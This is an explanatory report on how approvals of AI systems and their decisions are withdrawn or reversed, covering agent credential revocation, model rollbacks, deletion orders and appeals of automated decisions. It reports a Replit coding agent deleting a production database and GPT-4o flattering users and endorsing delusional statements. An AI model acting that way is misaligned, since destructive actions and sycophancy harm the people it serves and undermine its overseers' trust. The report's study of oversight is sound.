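A committee can cancel an approval in a minute because this only requires a decision. Cancelling an AI agent's access to other computer systems can take longer, since the change has to reach each system. If a developer has let the public download a model, nobody can take back all the copies.

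### Withdrawing an approval

In the United States, institutional review boards (IRBs) oversee research on human subjects and can withdraw approval from a study already under way. The federal rule, eCFR's *§ 46.113 Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*, allows this when the researchers are not following the board's requirements or when the research "has been associated with unexpected serious harm to subjects".

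A board can act on a breach of its requirements without showing that anyone was harmed, or on serious harm without showing that the researchers did anything wrong. The words "associated with" suggest that it also need not prove what caused the harm.

A hospital committee might approve AI software knowing that it will miss five in every hundred urgent cases. Missing five would then be no reason to revoke the approval, but missing fifteen would be, because that many misses would be unexpected. The committee can tell whether the error rate is unexpected only if it wrote down the expected rate when it approved the software.

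Neither ground clearly covers a system whose operating conditions have changed. Michigan Medicine reportedly switched off its sepsis model because a new mix of patients caused a run of spurious alerts, not because of a broken rule or a serious injury. Universities' own policies can be broader. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *113.1 Organization Policy on Suspension or Termination of IRB Approved Research* (2025) also lists findings from continuing review, monitoring visits and audits as grounds. An AI committee could add a ground for cases where the evidence behind the approval no longer holds.

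The federal rule requires the board to give its reasons and report promptly to the researcher, the institution's officials and the head of the relevant government department or agency. It does not require the board to warn the researcher first. The board can therefore act quickly to protect subjects in danger, but a researcher with a good answer may not be heard until after the study has stopped. An AI committee could act without notice when people are at risk and give a week or two's notice for problems such as an overdue test report.

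Johns Hopkins's boards suspend or terminate studies at a convened meeting, although a board chair or a designated senior official can also do so in some circumstances. At Marywood University, the provost or assistant provost can do so in an urgent situation. These officials cannot approve research that the board has not approved. At OpenAI, by contrast, leadership can approve a release that the Safety Advisory Group opposed. A company that copied the universities' rule would let its executives stop a system that the committee had approved, but not release one it had refused.

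Stopping a study can endanger its subjects, who may be halfway through a treatment. Florida State University's procedure for suspensions and terminations therefore provides for safety follow-up, continued reports of harm, and notice to current and former subjects. Under UTHealth's *Suspensions and Terminations* (2008), the board can reinstate a suspended study's approval, with or without additional restrictions, or continue the suspension.

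A hospital needs similar arrangements if it revokes approval for software that recommends insulin doses. Doctors have to take over the dosing, patients need to know that the software recommended their earlier doses, and staff should keep recording any harm that appears later. The committee also has to review any other approvals that relied on this one, such as approval of a second program whose errors the dosing software was expected to catch. Listing these dependencies at approval saves staff from discovering them when something fails.

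### Withdrawing an agent's access

An AI agent works through accounts and credentials (digital proof that it may use a service). Perez distinguishes hard stops, which revoke an agent's identity and authorisations, from soft stops, which reduce its permissions or its access to tools. For example, a company could close its purchasing agent's accounts or remove only its ability to pay.

In either case the agent may keep working for a while. Many services accept an access token, a credential with an expiry time, without checking with the issuer whether access has since been revoked. The agent can therefore keep using the token until it expires. Microsoft's access tokens last one hour by default, after which the software has to get a new one.

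An agent gets a new access token by using a second credential, a refresh token, which can last 14 days or more according to *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation unfold* (Mohammad, 2024). If an administrator cancels only the access token, the agent can therefore still get another.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets the internet standard for cancelling tokens. The final draft states that a revoked token becomes invalid immediately, but that in practice the revocation may reach some servers before others.

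Suppose a purchasing agent pays one invoice a minute. It receives a one-hour token at 9:00, and an administrator revokes its access at 9:10. If the payment service checks only the token's expiry time, the agent can pay 50 more invoices before 10:00. The maximum number of payments after a revocation depends on how the service is notified of it.

| How the revocation takes effect | Longest delay | Most invoices the agent can still pay |
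|---|---|---|
| A one-hour token expires | 60 minutes | 60 |
| A five-minute token expires | 5 minutes | 5 |
| The issuer notifies the service within 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 |
| The notice never arrives, and a 28-hour token expires | 28 hours | 1,680 |
| The service checks with the issuer before every payment | Almost none | 0 or 1 |

An agent using five-minute tokens has to renew them twelve times an hour. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) points out that renewals slow the agent's work, and so does checking every transaction with the issuer. Live checks also mean that no payments can go through while the issuer is offline. Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk.

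Microsoft now has the issuer notify participating services when, for example, an administrator disables an account. The change usually takes effect almost immediately, but can take up to 15 minutes. Because services receive these notices, Microsoft lets tokens in these sessions last up to 28 hours, which makes a missed notice more serious. If an administrator changes a group's membership instead of revoking access directly, the change can take up to a day to take effect.

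Microsoft's documentation mainly covers human users. Protecting software in the same way is a more recent concern. *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026), from Office 365 for IT Pros, discusses an August 2026 post about instant revocation for service principals, the identities that programs use.

An organisation can also limit the damage without making revocation faster. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends credentials that allow a fixed number of operations. With a limit of 20 payments, the purchasing agent could make at most 20 more, however late the revocation arrived, but it would also need a new credential after every 20 legitimate payments. Because a single payment can be very large, the company should also cap the total amount.

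Agents that pass authority to other agents are harder to cut off. A travel-booking agent might let one agent book flights and another book hotels, each with its own token. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls revocation along such chains "largely unsolved", because the system has no clear way to tell every holder of a delegated token that the original permission has ended. Parecki (2026), in *Global Token Revocation*, proposes a single request that would cancel all of a user's tokens at one issuing server. Tokens from other companies' servers would need separate requests.

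Even cancelling every token may not stop all of an agent's work. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) explains that a token may already have started a long-running job, or authorised the first step of a transaction whose last step never checks the token. Its protocol treats everything as open or unknown until someone confirms that it is closed.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives each agent one of four states: registered, active, suspended or retired. Revoking an agent's access then doesn't require deleting its account, which would be a poor approach because investigators may need the records. The paper also recommends a fresh approval when an agent gains new tools. An agent that a committee approved to read calendars can do far more once someone connects it to email or payments, even if nobody has changed its code.

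### Repairing what the agent has done

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) cites an incident in which an AI coding agent at the software company Replit deleted a production database, which holds the live data a business depends on. Cancelling the agent's password afterwards would not have restored the data.

Different kinds of action have to be repaired in different ways. To recover a payment, the company has to persuade the bank or the recipient to return it. Staff can restore a deleted file from a backup, but they lose any changes made since the last copy. They can correct a sent message, but the recipient may already have read or forwarded the original. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that no later action can undo a disclosure to outsiders.

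Suddenly revoking an agent's access can also leave staff unsure whether its last action went through. If an agent sends a $5,000 payment and loses access before the bank replies, staff won't know whether the supplier got the money. If they pay again, they may send $10,000 in total. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends recording the request, the permission that allowed it and the fact that its outcome is unknown, and using the same identifier for every attempt at the same operation. A bank that supports such identifiers can then recognise the second payment as a repeat of the first.

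### Rolling back a model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it with an earlier version for everyone at once. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update on 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, it also endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

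By Sunday OpenAI could see the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the problem. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version first, according to a post by Altman quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that OpenAI announced the completed rollback on 30 April.

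In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account describes several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training when users gave its answers a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company called this an early assessment.

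Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call". It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even without a precise measurement. In 2026 it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over honesty, which is consistent with that promise.

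The rollback was quick because OpenAI still had the earlier version and controlled the servers. But it also removed any improvements in the update, which was meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. It could not undo anything users had already done on the model's advice. An organisation that relies on rollback should check regularly that the old version still works and has no security flaw that the newer version fixed.

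### Orders to delete a model

A public authority may seek the destruction of a model because of how a company built it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, used this remedy against Everalbum, which made the photo app Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had promised to apply face recognition only if users chose it, but had turned it on automatically for everyone outside three US states and the European Union. The company also allegedly kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts.

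The final order dates from 6 May 2021. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which sets out its terms, gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy any model or algorithm it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users, including images of their faces. Under that wording, a model would have to be destroyed even if only one photo in a training set of millions came from Ever. A company can reliably comply with such an order only if it has records of which data it used to develop each model.

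Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material that another law or a court required it to preserve, but it had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why. The FTC could also demand records and interview staff who agreed to speak. These powers made a false statement risky, although no inspection can rule out a hidden copy.

Everalbum agreed to the order without admitting the allegations and gave up its right to challenge it in court, so the case does not establish whether a court would impose deletion on a company that resisted.

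Deletion keeps a company from profiting from data that it should not have used. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, reports that FTC Commissioner Rohit Chopra contrasted the order with earlier cases against Google and Facebook. Google paid $170 million and Facebook paid $5 billion, but neither had to give up algorithms derived from the data. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the FTC first ordered such a deletion in its 2019 case against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and did so again in December 2023 in a case about the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's allegedly discriminatory use of AI.

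The FTC has since become more reluctant. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told the FTC to review earlier investigations and final orders that might burden AI innovation (Holland & Knight, 2026). That December, the FTC set aside its final order against the AI company Rytr, according to Krawiec, a lawyer at Skadden. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador called deletion one of "the more extreme measures" but said all options remained available (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

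On the day Meador spoke, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that required no deletion. OkCupid had given about three million user photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company, in 2014. Almost 12 years later, in April 2026, Clarifai certified that it had deleted the photos, and it told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models trained on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* notes that nobody knows whether licensed copies or models derived from the originals still exist elsewhere.

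### Published weights

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer. The developer can later take down the download page, but people keep the copies they already have. If 10,000 people have downloaded the weights and 9,990 of them delete their copies, any of the other ten can still put the model back online.

Legal orders face the same difficulty. A developer that ends the model's licence can sue users it can identify, but a criminal running the model in private has little reason to care. A recall under the EU AI Act would require the authority to find the copies first. A corrected version protects only the people who install it.

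Safeguards are also weaker when a model's weights are published. Users can retrain the model to answer requests it used to refuse, and the developer cannot monitor their use through its own servers. A committee considering publication should therefore assess what the model can do without its refusals.

This permanence also benefits users. Researchers can keep studying the same version, and a business can keep using a model after its developer closes. When the US government's order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 from everyone, customers lost access the same day. If they had downloaded the weights, they would still have had a working model, though the law might have limited how they could use it.

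A developer can offer a model on its own servers for several months before publishing the weights. This gives the committee evidence from ordinary use while the developer can still roll back the release. That evidence does not cover misuse that becomes practical only when people can retrain the model themselves.

### How much scrutiny a step needs

Steps that are harder to undo need more scrutiny beforehand. For example, a model might have a 1% chance of a flaw that does $100,000 of harm a day. If the developer can roll the model back within five days, the expected harm is $5,000. If it publishes the weights and the harm continues for two years, the expected harm is $730,000. A $50,000 review that would find the flaw half the time reduces the expected harm by $2,500 in the first case and $365,000 in the second, so it is worth paying for only if the developer plans to publish the weights.

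The calculation depends on people noticing the flaw promptly and on a rollback ending the harm, and neither is certain. A model that misleads someone about a medical symptom can cause a permanent injury on its first day, even if the developer can easily replace it. The committee therefore has to consider both whether the developer can withdraw the system and whether its effects can be undone.

Sometimes an organisation can make a step easier to undo instead of reviewing it more closely. It can hold an agent's payments for an hour before sending them, or move deleted files to a folder that staff empty every month.

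Applying the rule too widely takes up too much of reviewers' time. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each one, the reviews take more than eight hours. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of its models' actions through its public programming interface appeared irreversible. At that rate, a person who reviewed only the irreversible actions would check eight a day, which would take four minutes.

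The estimate relies on classifications by Anthropic's own model, Claude, and staff could not inspect the underlying data by hand because of privacy rules. It also covers only Anthropic's customers, and about half of their agents' actions were in software engineering. Agents in banks or hospitals might take irreversible actions much more often. Even a rate of 0.8% means 8,000 irreversible actions per million, and the savings depend on software that can identify them before they happen.

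People also seem to stop approving every step as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it work without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which Anthropic interprets as a shift towards active monitoring. Monitoring works for actions people can undo, but interrupting the agent can't undo an email it has already sent to a customer.

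Extra scrutiny can cause irreversible harm. If a hospital delays useful diagnostic software for six months because its committee treats every approval as permanent, some patients may be diagnosed too late for treatment. A limited trial with a tested rollback plan would let the hospital help patients sooner and still withdraw the software if it performed badly.

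## Reversing decisions AI systems have made about people

After a committee halts a faulty system, the decisions the system has already made about people, such as refusing a loan, closing an account or imposing a debt, remain in force until someone reverses them.

### The steps of a reversal

Suppose a benefits agency's software stops a woman's housing payments of €600 a month because it has confused her with a person of the same name who moved abroad. She has missed two payments by the time the agency reads her complaint. A full reversal takes six steps:

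1. Suspend the decision's effects. The agency resumes her payments during the review, so that she doesn't lose her flat while she waits.
2. Obtain the record and the reasons. The reviewer needs the data the software used, the version that was running and the rule or score that produced the result.
3. Decide afresh. An official with the authority to change the result weighs all the evidence, including anything the woman adds. Checking that the software followed its rules isn't enough, because the rules may be wrong.
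4. Restore her position. The agency pays the missing €1,200 and corrects her record at any other office that received it.
5. Compensate her for losses that the back payment doesn't cover, such as her landlord's late fee.
6. Correct the cause. The agency repairs the name matching and looks for other people it has confused.

Suspending a decision during an appeal can be expensive. Suppose 1,000 people appeal, each review takes two months, and 400 of them turn out not to be entitled to the money. If the agency suspends every decision, it pays those 400 people €480,000 that it may never recover. If it suspends none, the other 600 wait two months for €720,000 that it owes them, and some may be evicted. A partial suspension can help when the decision might be right. For example, a bank that has closed an account over suspected fraud could let the customer pay rent from it but block transfers abroad.

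Three European laws cover parts of this sequence.

| Step | GDPR, Article 22 | EU AI Act, Article 86 | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the effects | No | No | No |
| Give reasons | Through other articles | Yes | Yes, in writing for serious decisions |
| Decide afresh | Human intervention and a right to contest | No | Review by the platform |
| Restore the position | Not expressly | No | Yes, if the decision infringed the worker's rights |
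| Compensate | Through another article, for a breach | No | Yes, for an infringement |
| Correct the cause | No | No | Yes, after an infringement |

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22, reproduced in DPO Centre's *Article 22*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An automatic loan refusal would normally be covered, but a film recommendation would not.

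A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must provide its own safeguards, and PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller* recommends that these include at least the same three rights. The guidance adds that the reviewer needs the authority to change the decision and should consider any new information the person provides.

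Article 22 entitles a person to a review, but it doesn't guarantee a different result or stop the decision from taking effect during the review. Under another article, the company normally has a month to say what it has done about the request, or up to three months if the request is complex.

The word "solely" could leave a large loophole. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes processing as automated when it happens without human intervention, so a company might try to escape the rule by having an employee click "approve" on every result. Courts have narrowed this loophole. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Earlier that year, the Amsterdam Court of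 Appeal found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers was little more than symbolic.

Lawyers have also disagreed about whether Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition or only a right that people may invoke, as Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) explain in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*. If it is a prohibition, a company that automates decisions without a valid exception breaks the law from the start, even if nobody complains. If it is only a right, the company can continue until someone objects. The Court of Justice treated it as a prohibition in the SCHUFA case.

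The proposed Digital Omnibus would replace the right in Article 22 of the GDPR with a provision setting out when automated decisions are permitted, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. National governments agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, and talks with the European Parliament will begin once the Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

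### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

A person who wants to contest a decision has to know how the organisation reached it. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The deployer, such as a bank or employer, must provide the explanation.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act is wider than Article 22 of the GDPR in that it covers decisions a person made on the basis of an AI system's output. It is otherwise narrower, covering only certain high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It also applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same right. This reduces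 its scope, because the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the GDPR already entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated decision. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, Article 86 may have limited practical impact for this reason.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation, but not to a review or a reversal. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. "The system recorded a missed payment in March" would do that, unlike "Your application scored 412", because the applicant could produce the receipt.

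Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, because it is not among the exceptions in the amended timetable reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains, so until December 2027 a company could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain.

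### The Platform Work Directive

Couriers and drivers who find work through apps have a more complete set of rights on paper. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and name a contact person who can discuss them.

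The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply in writing. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay adequate compensation. It must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, which may mean modifying the system or ending its use. Neither of the other two articles contains such a duty.

The directive also requires reviewers to have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and it bars the platform from dismissing or disciplining them for doing so. A reviewer who reinstates many couriers therefore has some protection from a manager who wants fewer reinstatements.

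The duty to correct applies only if there is an infringement, so a harsh but lawful decision can stand. The platform reviews its own decision, although governments must also ensure that workers have access to impartial dispute resolution. A correction can be due before the platform has to reply to the worker, because the two weeks for correcting a decision run from the decision and the two weeks for replying run from the worker's request. If a platform closes a courier's account on 1 March and she asks for a review on 11 March, it has until 25 March to reply, but any correction was due by 15 March.

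EU governments had to write the directive's rules into national law by 2 December 2026. All but four member states missed the deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported for EUobserver in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), which adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already met parts of the directive. In late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not yet published a draft law, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026).

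The directive binds governments, so in a country that has not put it into national law, a courier generally cannot enforce it against a private platform in court, though she can still use the GDPR. The European Commission can take governments that implement a directive late to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over delays to a different directive. A Commission spokesperson quoted in Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) said the Commission was monitoring progress and would act when necessary.

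### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board can reverse the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up, many of which Meta's software makes initially. The board has this power because Meta agreed to obey its rulings, which no statute requires Meta to do.

Users can appeal to the board after losing an appeal within Meta, and Meta can also refer cases. The board receives far more appeals than it can hear, so a committee of its members selects cases that are difficult, important and likely to affect many other users. A panel of five members usually decides each case.

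| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| User appeals after Meta's final answer | 15 days |
| Board decides an ordinary case | Normally 90 days |
| Board decides an urgent case | Up to 30 days, and sometimes as little as 48 hours |
| Meta carries out the ruling | 7 days |
| Meta responds to policy recommendations | 60 days |

The board's ruling on a post binds Meta unless carrying it out would break the law. Meta has also promised to apply the ruling to identical posts in the same context where that is technically feasible. Meta can refuse the board's policy recommendations as long as it responds publicly.

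An oversight board's recommendations can affect many more people than its rulings. In 2020 Meta's software removed a Brazilian user's Instagram post about breast cancer because some of its photos showed nipples. Meta restored the post after its Oversight Board selected the case. The board still issued a ruling in January 2021, and recommended that Meta improve its software's recognition of posts about breast cancer. Meta did so, and in one month of 2023 it sent human reviewers thousands of posts that its software would previously have removed.

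By late 2025 the board had made more than 300 recommendations, and by its own count Meta had implemented or was making progress on about three-quarters of them. That share can include changes still in progress that users have yet to see.

The board's annual reports show high overturn rates. In 2022 the board received nearly 1.3 million appeals, published 12 decisions and overturned Meta in three-quarters of them. In 2023 it published more than 50 and overturned Meta in about 90%. Part of the increase came from a new kind of short decision for cases where Meta had already admitted its mistake.

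These rates are a poor measure of how often Meta is wrong. Suppose a company makes a million decisions and gets 2% of them wrong. If a board picks 50 doubtful cases and overturns 40, its overturn rate is 80%. If it picked 50 at random, it would expect to find one error. Because the board chose doubtful cases, its overturn rate could also be 80% if the company were wrong 0.1% or 20% of the time.

To estimate the overall error rate, the board would need a random sample that included decisions nobody had appealed. If it checked 1,000 random decisions and found 20 errors, it could be fairly confident that the true rate was between 1% and 3%. The board instead chooses cases to settle hard questions about Meta's rules.

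### Why individual appeals miss a systematic fault

Suppose an agency's software makes 100,000 decisions and gets 10,000 of them wrong. If 5% of the people wronged appeal, the agency receives 500 appeals. If 60% of those succeed, it corrects 300 decisions, or 3% of the errors, and the other 9,700 wrong decisions stand.

| What the agency does | Errors it corrects |
|---|---|
| Hears appeals as above | 300 |
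| Decides every appeal correctly | 500 |
| Gets twice as many wronged people to appeal | 600 |
| Does both | 1,000 |
| Rechecks all 100,000 decisions and finds 90% of the errors | 9,000 |

Even a perfect appeal body can help only people who appeal. Many people don't know they can appeal, can't find the papers they need or assume the computer must be right. The 5% figure is plausible because ProPublica reported in 2023 that the American health insurer Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal against denials from one of its automated review systems.

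According to the health policy organisation KFF, patients and doctors appealed about 12% of the treatment requests that private Medicare insurers refused in 2023. The insurers at least partly overturned 82% of the refusals that were appealed, or about one in ten of all refusals. Both staff and software made these decisions, and nobody knows how many of the unappealed refusals were also wrong.

An organisation can reverse nearly every decision that people appeal and still repeat the error. Meta added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of images that its software removes automatically. The Oversight Board found that 215 users had appealed against the removals and 98% had won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the board, so its software continued to remove new copies.

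A committee can set a trigger for a wider review so that corrections don't go only to people who appeal. If an agency usually overturns 10% of appealed decisions and the figure for one type of decision rises to 60%, the committee could suspend decisions of that type and have staff find everyone affected by the same rule. Those people should get a correction without having to appeal. This works only if the agency records which rule produced each decision and someone counts the successful appeals by rule.

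### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, led to one of the largest known reversals of automated decisions. Its software used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

This gives the wrong answer for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, correctly reporting no income. The software would assume she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 when she was unemployed, and calculate a debt. She would then have to find old payslips to disprove it.

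| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2015 | The government began a pilot |
| September 2016 | It introduced the automated version nationally |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member ruled that averaged income could not establish a debt |
| November 2019 | The government stopped relying on averaging alone, and the Federal Court declared one woman's debt invalid |
| May 2020 | The government promised refunds of A$721 million on 470,000 debts |
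| June 2021 | The Federal Court approved a settlement that included A$112 million in compensation |
| July 2023 | A royal commission published its findings |
| September 2025 | The government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation |

Individual appeals succeeded early but did not stop the scheme. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, made the March 2017 ruling and reached the same conclusion in four more cases that year. The department did not appeal to a higher body, which could have tested the method, and it kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt could not easily learn his reasoning.

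The first court challenge also ended without a ruling on the method. Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019 with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, but the government dropped her debt, so the court no longer had a reason to decide whether the scheme was lawful. Legal Aid then brought a second case for Deanna Amato, and in November the government conceded that her debt had no valid basis.

The government could then reverse the debts in bulk, without waiting for hundreds of thousands of people to appeal, because the debts shared a single flaw and it could identify the ones that relied on averaging. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the 2021 settlement, he found that the government had raised at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

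Refunds repaid the money but did not compensate people for having been without it. The first settlement's A$112 million, shared equally among those 381,000 people, would have been less than A$300 each before legal costs. The further A$475 million followed an appeal that used evidence from the royal commission about what officials had known.

Some of the harm could not be undone. The commission heard from two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts. It called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Averaging continued for more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling. A committee with the power to suspend all debts of this kind could have done so in response to that ruling.

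### Michigan's MiDAS system

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the Michigan unemployment agency's fraud-detection software, MiDAS, accused benefit claimants of fraud, sometimes without human involvement. A person found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits and could owe a penalty of four times that amount. The agency later checked how often MiDAS had been wrong.

In its first review, the agency checked 22,427 accusations that the software had made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. In a larger review in 2017, it found that 85% of about 40,000 automated accusations were wrong, as were 44% of about 22,600 accusations in which staff had played some part. These percentages are much better estimates of the error rate than the share of appeals that succeed, because the agency also checked the cases of people who had not complained.

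The lower error rate in cases with human involvement suggests that staff caught some errors, though the rate may also be lower because staff handled different kinds of case. Even if staff caused the whole difference, more than two in five of the accusations they were involved in were still wrong.

### Whether human reviewers correct the errors

A legal right to human review offers little protection if the reviewer usually agrees with the software. Ben Green made this criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He concluded from earlier experiments that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and shift the blame for errors to frontline staff.

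Green would let an agency use an algorithm only if it first justified using one at all and then showed with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. A strict version of this test could also keep out software that makes fewer mistakes than the staff it replaces.

Experiments published in 2025 support his doubts. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul and colleagues asked about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI system that discriminated or one designed to be fair. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their review did little to remove the discrimination.

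In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose among equally qualified candidates of different races for 16 kinds of job. Without AI advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. Participants given severely biased AI recommendations followed them about 90% of the time. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand reduced the bias in their choices by only 13%.

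Training may not be enough either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained to use AI, into two groups. Each doctor worked through six medical cases with advice from a language model. The group that received only correct advice scored about 85%, while the group that received deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73%. The trial was small, but the doctors were qualified to spot the mistakes and were free to ignore the advice.

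People sometimes catch errors, especially when they have other information. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) is a study of a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault had caused the county's software to show staff some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records.

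An appeal reviewer is in some ways more like the hotline staff than the participants in the hiring experiments, because the reviewer hears from a person who disputes the result and may have documents that prove it wrong. None of these studies tested appeals directly, so they don't show how often reviewers would correct errors. But they do give reasons to have the reviewer look at the person's evidence and write down a provisional decision before seeing the software's result.

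The reviewer also needs enough time. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors signed off on more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed a doctor cannot read a patient's file, so the signature shows only that a human took part. Cigna disputed the report's description of its process.

An organisation can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by mixing files with known errors into their ordinary work. If they correct 30 of 50 planted errors, they are catching about 60%, though with so few files the true rate could be from about 46% to 74%. The planted files have to look like real appeals, with incomplete papers and an explanation in the person's own words. Otherwise reviewers may recognise the test and take more care than usual.

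## How committees are bypassed, weakened or overruled

A committee can have power in name only, like a reviewer who signs whatever the software recommends. Managers may start using a system without asking the committee, or staff and investors may force the committee to back down. The company may also rewrite the rules the committee enforces, or give members too little time and help to enforce them.

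### The GPT-4 test in India

Before OpenAI created the SSC, it shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its largest investor. The board was supposed to check new models for major risks before the public could use them.

In late 2022 Microsoft was testing a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, with users in India. Some OpenAI employees believed the chatbot contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. In a June 2024 New York Times article, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval for the test. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely.

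Microsoft's account of its chat tests in India has changed. In a February 2023 statement quoted by Semafor, the company said it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, using "earlier models". In June 2024 its spokesperson Frank Shaw told the New York Times that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet summarising a New Yorker investigation.

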